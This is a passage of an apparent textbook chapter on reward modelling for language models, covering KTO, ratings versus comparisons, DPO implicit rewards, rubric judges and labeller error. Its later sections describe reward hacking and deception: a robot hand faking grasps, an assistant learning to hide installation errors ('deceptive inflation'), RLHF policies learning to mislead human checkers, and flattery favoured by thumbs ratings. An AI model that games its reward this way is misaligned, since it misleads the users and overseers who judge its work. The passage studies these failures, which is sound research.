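For thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, a developer can treat the reward as the log-odds of a thumbs-up. The loss is −log σ(r) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(−r) for a thumbs-down, as in any two-way classifier. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without a separate reward model. They define the reward as the change in the policy's own log-probability of a response, r = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], and use the loss

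1 − σ(β(r − z₀)) for a thumbs-up

1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a thumbs-down

Here z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. To lower the loss on a response with a thumbs-up, the policy has to raise that response's probability by more than the policy's overall drift from the reference model. The idea of a reference point comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to one. Developers can give the rarer label more weight. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a weight of 10 to 15 on each thumbs-up.

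The KTO loss is flat at both extremes, so labels that strongly contradict the policy have little effect on training. If β(r − z₀) is −6 for a response with a thumbs-up, the gradient has a magnitude of about 0.002, compared with nearly 1 under the classifier's loss at the same value. An accidental click therefore does little harm, but the policy may also fail to learn from correct labels that are hard to fit.

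Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a test of school mathematics, the KTO policy solved 53.5% of the problems and the DPO policy 40.0%. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one response from each pair. But they derived the thumbs from comparisons, counting each winner as a thumbs-up and each loser as a thumbs-down. So while the result is good evidence for the loss function, it is weak evidence that thumbs given to individual responses are as informative as comparisons.

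*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to models that write code. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest adapting scores for KTO by counting those above a threshold as thumbs-up and giving extreme scores more weight. Thumbs ratings are easy to collect from users, but they can favour flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025.

### Predicting several attributes

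A single score doesn't show why a rater liked a response. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rate each response on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model with five outputs learns to predict these ratings by minimizing squared error, and the developer uses a weighted sum of the predictions as the reward.

When a reward is a weighted sum of scores, changing the weights can change which response wins. Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, while B scores 3 and 4. With equal weights, B wins by 7 to 6. If helpfulness counts three times as much as correctness, A wins by 14 to 13. The developer can choose the weights by hand or learn them. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, uses a small extra network to set the weights based on the prompt, so different qualities can matter for different requests.

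Training on extra attributes does not necessarily make a reward model more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4%, and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%. The five-attribute model is easier to inspect, though, because a developer can see, for example, that a response scored well for correctness but was too long.

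### Lenient and strict raters

Suppose two people rate answers from 1 to 10, and both think answer B is 2 points better than answer A. One rater is lenient and the other strict, and each rates only one of the answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 7 | not rated (would give 9) |
| Strict rater | not rated (would give 3) | 5 |
| Prediction from pooled ratings | 7 | 5 |

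Suppose a lenient rater would give answer A a 7 and answer B a 9, while a strict rater would give them a 3 and a 5. If the lenient rater scores only A and the strict rater scores only B, a regression on the pooled ratings ranks A first, although both raters prefer B. More data would not help if lenient raters kept receiving answers like A. Having each rater compare both answers avoids the problem because any constant leniency cancels out, and here both raters would put B two points above A.

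Subtracting each rater's average score would leave both answers at 0 here. The developer needs to distinguish a lenient rater from one who saw better answers. One way is to have both people rate a shared answer, C. If the lenient rater gives it 8 and the strict rater gives it 4, the lenient rater scores 4 points higher, so A's 7 is equivalent to a 3 from the strict rater, and B ranks first. The developer can also assign many answers to each rater at random, so that the average quality each one sees is about the same.

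One shared answer is enough to make raters' scores comparable only if the raters differ by a constant. If one rater also spreads scores more widely, the developer needs at least two shared answers of different quality. If standards shift over time, as they did with the virtual dog, raters have to rescore the shared answers periodically.

### Tests of ratings against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They also tested whether comparisons were easier to learn from than scores, by training a reward model to predict each clip's true total reward with squared error. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that it was hard to predict by regression. On Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards to little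 more than their sign, the two methods often performed very differently, but neither was consistently better. A program supplied all the labels in this test, so the results don't show how well people give scores.

Wang and colleagues ran a closer test with human judgements of the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated both responses to a prompt, then said which was better and by how much. On RewardBench, a regression model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5%. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference raised the Bradley–Terry score to 92.7%, so the two formats were about equally good once the comparisons included strength. However, the annotators saw both responses before rating either, so their ratings may have been more consistent than if they had seen each response alone.

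The comparisons did pick up finer differences than the scores, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues also found that Bradley–Terry models trained poorly on preferences inferred from differences in ratings. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), consists of preferences, and its developers trained their Bradley–Terry models with the same strength-weighted loss.

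Ratings have done better in recent robotics experiments. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons and four other kinds of feedback in ten environments. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across these environments, and both ratings and comparisons did worse when the researchers added noise. But the noise was random and did not simulate consistently lenient or strict raters, so the experiments left out the main practical disadvantage of ratings.

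Kharyal and colleagues report that, on simulated robots, R4 matched or beat earlier methods that learn from ratings or comparisons. They also tested it on two tasks with ratings from real people, and it beat the earlier band-based method despite large differences between participants. They cite a 2024 study in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing and had more success with it. A judgement can be easy to give and still be inconsistent, so this does not contradict Christiano and colleagues.

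Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried to get the advantages of both formats. Labellers saw two responses and stated how much they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum then fitted the gap in reward between the two responses to that amount, w, using the loss (r(better) − r(worse) − w)². To correct for differences between labellers, they divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. The labellers reported that naming an amount took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

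A policy trained on these amounts produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, about as often as a policy trained with DPO on plain comparisons (51.1%). When the researchers weighted each case by the stated amount, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. The policy trained on amounts did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This trade-off is intended, because the amounts give less weight to differences that matter little.

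### When to use each format

Ratings work better when a developer needs an absolute standard, for example to remove every poor answer from a training set. The HelpSteer2 regression predicts scores of roughly 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on RewardBench, which can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Ratings also suit settings where people see one response at a time, as most chatbot users do.

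Comparisons are safer than ratings when many people with different standards each judge only a few responses, or when the responses are close in quality. They also suit training in which the policy keeps improving, because the rater judges both responses by whatever standard they hold at the time. Comparisons don't show how good a response is in absolute terms, but this does little harm in reinforcement learning or best-of-n. If some improvements matter far more than others, labellers should also say how much better the preferred response is.

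When annotators already see two responses, it makes sense to collect both ratings and comparisons. Wang and colleagues first trained a model on the helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on the comparisons with the strength-weighted loss. The model scored 93.7% on RewardBench, higher than the models trained on either format alone.

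## Reward models built from language models

To learn from comparisons or ratings of text, a developer needs a network that turns a prompt and a response into a reward. Developers typically build this network from a pretrained language model, which has learned a great deal about language before any training on human judgements. There are four main ways to get a reward from such a model.

| Form | What goes in | What the model computes | What comes out |
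|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | A prompt and a response | A weighted sum of the network's last internal values | One number |
| Implicit reward | A prompt and a response | How much likelier training has made the response | One number |
| Generative judge | A prompt, one or more responses and sometimes a rubric | Written reasons or verdicts | Scores or a choice, extracted from the text |
| Process reward model | A prompt and a response split into steps | A judgement at the end of each step | One number per step |

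### Scalar heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, the network condenses what it has read so far into a hidden representation, a list of numbers that is often a few thousand long. Normally, a final layer turns this list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, the developer replaces that layer with a scalar head, a list of weights w as long as the hidden representation h. The reward is

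r(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

where h is the representation at the last token, after the network has read the whole prompt x and response y. This is the design that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. Training usually adjusts the whole network along with the head.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one comparison changes the scores of other responses. If training adjusts only the head, the reward of a new response changes in proportion to

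h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The new response gains reward if its representation lines up better with the chosen response than with the rejected one. It need not share any words with the chosen response, so a scalar head can reward a paraphrase it has never seen. The same mechanism can spread errors. If the network represents confident fabrications much like confident facts, a comparison that favours a fact also raises the score of fabrications.

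A scalar head outputs only a score, so a developer can't see why a response scored well. It also outputs the same score each time for the same response, so using more computation to score it repeatedly adds no information.

### Implicit rewards

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model can serve as a reward model without a new head. Their derivation starts from the policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty:

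π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x), the rescaling factor, is the sum of π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. But the last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for one comparison becomes

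loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

DPO trains the policy directly on this loss, without generating any responses during training. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The reward gap is then 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted 53% chance that people prefer the chosen response. A 73% chance requires a gap of 1, for which the ratio of the two probabilities must grow about 22,000-fold. If both responses have 100 tokens, making each token of the chosen response about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely is enough.

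Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at summarising and at answering single messages. A policy trained this way can also score responses it did not write. The implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the original model. Some developers use this reward to label new comparisons for further rounds of training.

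### How well implicit rewards generalise

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with scalar heads trained on the same data. In the main experiments, they trained three language models on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on unseen comparisons from the same dataset and from five others. On the same dataset, the scalar head was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, usually by a small margin. Across all the tests on unfamiliar data, the implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at worst.

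The difference also affected training. After one round of DPO, a small model's answers beat GPT-4's 10.1% of the time. Lin and colleagues then ran two more rounds on newly labelled comparisons, which raised the win rate to 13.9% when a scalar head supplied the labels but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

Razin and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

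| Test data | Accuracy of scalar head | Accuracy of implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen UltraFeedback comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same comparisons, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

They attribute the results in the first two rows to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so making one opening word more likely makes others less likely, especially close alternatives. If a policy learns to begin with "Yes", for example, the reward for beginning with "Certainly" may fall. In a small experiment, they trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, and both learned this perfectly. When they paraphrased the responses, the scalar head was still right every time, while the implicit reward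 was right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

Other researchers had suggested that implicit rewards do worse because the policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, because solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the scalar head, even though the policy never produced a valid route.

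Both studies found that implicit rewards are less reliable than a scalar head when familiar content appears in unfamiliar words. Their results differ on unseen comparisons from the training dataset, where Lin and colleagues found a tie and Razin and colleagues found implicit rewards more than ten points worse, so the size of the disadvantage probably depends on how the models are trained. The scalar head is not always more reliable on new subjects. When Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on mathematics and tested them on chat and code, both were right only about 51% of the time.

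### The argument that DPO is misspecified

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response. A real language model can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) argue in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can therefore fail even with unlimited, error-free data.

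In one example, a policy chooses among three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start θ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. Any change to θ that makes A more likely makes B less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A, with a true reward gap of 1, and DPO matches this gap by setting θ to 1/β. If β is 2, θ becomes 0.5, and the probabilities are about 51% for A, 19% for B and 31% for C. B, the best response, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 1.88. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have moved θ the other way, because that raises the average reward. DPO would have done the same if most of the comparisons had been between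 A and B. Whether DPO improves the policy or makes it worse can therefore depend on which pairs people compare.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable correction to the reward of each training response. A penalty steers these corrections towards ones that would not change the policy that reinforcement learning would find. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%.

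The theoretical point is sound, but the example favours reinforcement learning by assuming an accurate reward model. A scalar head also has limited capacity and may be unable to represent the true reward. The experiments compare AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants but not with reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much DPO loses in practice by skipping the separate reward model.

### Judges that write before they score

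A language model can also judge responses in words. In the simplest design, the developer asks it whether a response is good and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward. More elaborate judges write an evaluation before giving a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes one called DeepSeek-GRM. It receives a prompt and any number of responses, writes principles for judging them, critiques each response against those principles, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. A program then extracts the scores from the text.

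The team trained this judge on ordinary preference data. They first had a language model write many evaluations and fine-tuned it on those that gave the highest score to the response people preferred. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge scored the preferred response highest and −1 otherwise.

The judge samples its words at random, so each run can produce different principles and scores. Adding up the scores from several runs gives a better result. Two responses that both score 8 in one run may be far apart after 32 runs, when totals range from 32 to 320. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.9% with one run to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. The team also trained a reward model with a scalar head to recognise faulty evaluations. Counting only the 16 evaluations it rated highest raised accuracy to 72.8%.

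The principles help only if they are good. Without any principles, the trained judge's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5% when it gave its single most likely evaluation. But GPT-4o, which had no such training, judged difficult chat responses no better with principles it had written itself.

Written evaluation takes more computation, because the judge has to generate text for every score, while a scalar head only has to process the response. It can also be less accurate. On a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, DeepSeek-GRM was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a scalar model that the team built from the same language model.

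### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a common formula, in which the judge marks each criterion k as met (a = 1) or not met (a = 0) and a program computes

score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weights w reflect the importance of each criterion. In a weighted average, minor strengths can make up for a serious fault. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe without nuts, and the rubric gives a weight of 3 to leaving out nuts and a weight of 1 to each of five other criteria. A recipe with nuts that meets the other five criteria scores 5/8, while a nut-free recipe that meets only one of them scores 4/8.

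*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) separates hard rules, which an acceptable response can't break, from principles that a response can satisfy to some degree. Its rubric writer sees only the user's instruction, not the responses. A rubric written to explain why one response beat another may omit requirements that both met, and would then fail to penalize a later response that breaks one.

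Applying a rubric is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that medium-sized language models often struggle with complex instructions and with output with many fields, so it trains the judge before using it. Several stronger models score each response, and the judge earns reward for matching their median score on each criterion. This training does not check the judge's written reasoning.

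A language model judge can pick the better response and still give bad reasons. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a judge that writes its own criteria, compares two responses on each one, allowing ties, and then picks a winner. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the choice of winner, accuracy on that choice rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge can choose a winner from superficial cues, such as length, and then fill in criteria to match.

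They address this by training a second model that receives only one criterion at a time, without the judge's choice of response. The judge earns extra reward when its verdict on a criterion matches this model's. The team also used reference rubrics during training to guide the judge's choice of criteria. Accuracy then rose to 76.7% in picking the winning response and 65.8% on the criteria. About a third of the judge's verdicts on single criteria were still wrong. These errors matter most in systems that add up the verdicts to compute the reward. The answer key is also imperfect, because another language model extracted it from written human feedback.

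Rubrics have nevertheless spread quickly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though developers often document them only in part. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the policy itself as the judge and reports that scoring is very robust because the judge can draw on the policy's reasoning ability. Using one network for both roles could also let errors through, since a policy that makes a false claim in its own answer may well mark that claim correct when it scores one.

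### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a response. Developers have used these models mainly for mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Suppose a ten-line solution has an error in line 4. An ordinary reward model gives the whole solution one low score, while a process reward model can score lines 1 to 3 highly and line 4 poorly. These step scores show more precisely what the policy should change, and a search program can use them to abandon the solution at line 4.

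Razin and colleagues explain how to adapt both scalar heads and implicit rewards to score the individual steps of a response. A scalar head can read the hidden representation at the end of each step, not just at the end of the response. With an implicit reward, the developer takes the logarithm of the ratio between each step's probability under the trained policy and under the original model, given the steps before it. These logarithms add up to the logarithm for the whole response, so a DPO policy provides step scores without further training. But comparisons between whole responses constrain only the total. As with the robot clips of Christiano and colleagues, the network has to infer which parts mattered, and nobody has checked its score for any particular step.

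A developer who wants one score for the whole solution must combine the step scores, and each method has a weakness. If the scores are probabilities that each step is correct, multiplying them penalises length. Ten steps at 95% give 60%, and twenty give 36%. Taking the lowest score avoids this but ignores how many steps are doubtful. Adding up positive scores rewards the policy for padding its solution with true but useless steps. Step scores can also mislead when a solution corrects an earlier mistake, because the bad step still counts against a correct answer. Many responses, such as poems or condolence letters, have no steps that a person could mark right or wrong.

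### What the base model contributes

All four forms start from a language model that already has its own tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined whether these tendencies remain in the finished reward model. They studied ten leading reward models with public parameters, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

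Their method builds on exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This shows exactly which one-token answers the model rates highest and lowest, without sampling. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

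To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary, developed by psychologists, of words for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "family". The team compared how the ten models ranked these words across 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as it should if it reflects values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

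The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference is relative, because both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

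The same split appears in the language models themselves, both before and after they are trained to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues showed this partly with the formula for implicit rewards, treating Llama as if it were a further-trained version of Gemma. The plain log ratio gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would produce, so they multiplied each token's log ratio by its average probability under the two models. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap tended to grow with model size.

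The team then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that more data reduced the gap, though it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate it.

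A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and its gap with the other two did not close even after training on 100,000 comparisons. There was also a large gap between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had used a method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

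These experiments are good evidence that the base model matters, because the team's reward models differed in nothing else. They are weaker evidence about how much preference data it takes to remove the influence. The team trained only small models and used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training the whole network might change its values faster. One-word answers are also far from normal use, although the earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses. Christian and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards, so the effect on a finished chatbot is an inference. But if the policy comes from the same base model as the reward model, the KL penalty will not correct the bias, since it holds the policy close to a starting point with the same leanings.

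## When the judgements are wrong

A reward model can predict people's judgements perfectly and still be a poor guide to what they want. A labeller may press the wrong key, overlook a bug in a program, or favour an answer because it is flattering. Developers can mostly make up for random slips by collecting more data, but consistent mistakes become part of the reward, and more data only makes the model reproduce them more exactly.

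### Random and systematic errors

Even screened labellers often disagree. OpenAI chose the labellers for InstructGPT partly because they agreed with its researchers, yet they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Some of this disagreement comes from people wanting different things. If it all came from independent mistakes, and every pair had one right answer, each labeller would be wrong about 16% of the time.

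*Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured agreement between labellers with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.27 on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, and 0.39 on HelpSteer2. Agreement also depends on the question. In *AlignDiff* (2023), people who compared the movements of simulated robots agreed closely on simple attributes such as speed, but less on how human a movement looked.

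Suppose careful labellers would choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If tired labellers record the opposite of their choice in one comparison out of five, A's share falls to 64% and the gap to 0.57. A still scores higher, as it would at any rate of random reversal below 50%, but at one in five the developer needs about three times as many comparisons to be equally sure which answer people prefer.

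Random errors in judgements can change how a reward model ranks answers if they affect some qualities more than others. Suppose a correct dosage is worth 1.5 points and correct spelling 1 point, and labellers judge spelling well but reverse 30% of their judgements about dosage. The fitted value of a correct dosage falls to about 0.5 points. The reward model will then score a well-spelled answer with the wrong dosage above a misspelled answer with the right one, unless the data include direct choices between the two qualities.

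Discarding doubtful labels does not reliably solve the problem. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it generally did not help in early work on summarisation. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise found that summarisation worked better when the reward model's training data ranged from low to high agreement between labellers. One likely reason is that labellers disagree most about pairs of similar quality, which are also the most informative.

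Collecting more data doesn't remove systematic error, such as a preference for familiar formats that labellers share. High agreement between them doesn't rule it out, because a shared bias can make them agree more often.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that much of the apparent noise in human ratings is systematic. They draw on decades of research showing that people give opinions on questions they have never thought about, and choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Close votes could explain some of the flips, but removing unbiased noise should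 not move the averages this far. The remaining annotators may also have held different views from those removed, so some of the shift may not be a correction.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

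### Regret and summed reward

A careful labeller can still mislead a reward model if the model assumes the wrong theory of how people choose. The 2017 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip mainly by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. The two theories give different probabilities that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

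Summed reward: P(1 over 2) = σ(total reward of 1 − total reward of 2)

Regret: P(1 over 2) = σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

The regret of a clip is the sum, over its steps, of

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\* and Q\* are the total future rewards V and Q from the virtual dog experiment, except that the agent goes on to behave as well as possible instead of as it usually does. Regret is therefore the advantage with its sign reversed. If actions have predictable results, the sum simplifies to

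regret = V\*(start) − [total reward in the clip + V\*(end)]

Suppose an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| V\* at the start | −5 | −5 |
| V\* at the end | −3 | −7 |
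| Regret | 0 | 4 |

If people judge by summed reward, they should split evenly between the clips. If they judge by regret, about 98% should prefer the first.

To test the theories on people, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and most moves lose 1 or 2. They taught online workers these values as sums of money, let them drive the van, and then showed each worker 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

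Regret predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice people made, and the summed-reward model about 54%. The advantage was modest, and much of people's behaviour remained unexplained. With fewer than about 100 preferences, regret also produced near-optimal driving policies more often than summed reward did. With about 180 or more, both methods always produced them. The researchers had even collected extra comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward method.

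The two theories also differ in what unlimited data can reveal. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble either wins 11 or loses 10, with equal chances. People who judge by summed reward and never make mistakes will prefer a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss. They would answer the same way if a win were worth only 9, although the gamble would no longer be worth taking. Random mistakes help because people make more of them when the gap in reward is small, so their frequency shows how large the gap is. People who judge by regret reveal whether the gamble is worth taking even if they make no mistakes, because when it is, they prefer it even in clips where it loses.

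The regret model also depends on the strong assumption that people can recognise the best available behaviour. This is plausible for moving a van on a small grid, but less so for writing a legal brief or a large program.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes they judge by summed reward learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, instead of the reward (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*). In the grid example, each step towards the goal then scores 0 and each step away scores −2, although the true reward for both is −1.

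This mistake is harmless if the estimate is perfect. The best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves optimally. It even learns faster, because the score shows at once whether a step was good. This may help explain why the 2017 algorithm works well even though its model of how people choose is a poor fit.

Errors in the estimated reward can matter a great deal. Because comparisons don't determine the zero point, training might add 1.5 to the score of every step. A step towards the goal would then score 1.5 and a step away −0.5. The agent could earn 1 point each time it stepped forward and back, and would never reach the goal.

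In 1,080 simulated runs, the researchers compared treating the learned function as a reward with taking the action it scored highest. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and the researchers had correctly predicted the better one in 73 of those, based on whether the agent could gain reward by going in circles. They recommend including clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for every further step, because this pulls the best scores towards zero.

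Most language model training treats each response as a complete task. Training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring response to the current prompt, so the result is the same whether the score represents reward or advantage. The distinction would matter if developers added up scores over a long conversation.

### When people cannot see what happened

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp an object by comparing its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The judges could not see the difference, so real and apparent grasps earned the same reward.

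Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when people see only part of an agent's behaviour. They assume that a person forms beliefs about what probably happened and judges by the average reward under those beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward for a piece of behaviour becomes the sum, over everything that might have happened, of

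(how likely the person thinks it is, given what they saw) × (its true reward)

For example, suppose an AI assistant is asked to install software, and the user sees only a log. A failure with a visible error message is worth −1, a failure with the message hidden is worth −3 because it is harder to fix, and not trying is worth 0. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, the empty log scores −0.3, so the reward model learns to score a hidden error above a visible one. The assistant then has an incentive to hide errors, which disappears only if the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above one in three.

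Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy gains by making its work look better than it is. Suspicious users can cause the opposite fault, overjustification. If a user takes silence to mean the assistant did nothing, the policy may learn to print a long log that the user would rather not read. The researchers prove that, when what happened fully determines what people see, a policy that is best by the learned reward but not by the true one must show at least one of these faults.

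As a remedy, they tested building the person's beliefs into the formula. This found the best policy in three of four small simulated cases where the ordinary method failed. In the fourth, the comparisons could not have provided enough information, however many were collected. The researchers simulated the person and so knew that person's beliefs exactly, which is a large advantage over any real training run.

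### When people cannot check the answer

People can see every word of a wrong answer and still approve it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this more likely. The 7-billion-parameter policies either answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. For each question, the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in training.

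The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, they first watched how people checked code. These people wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

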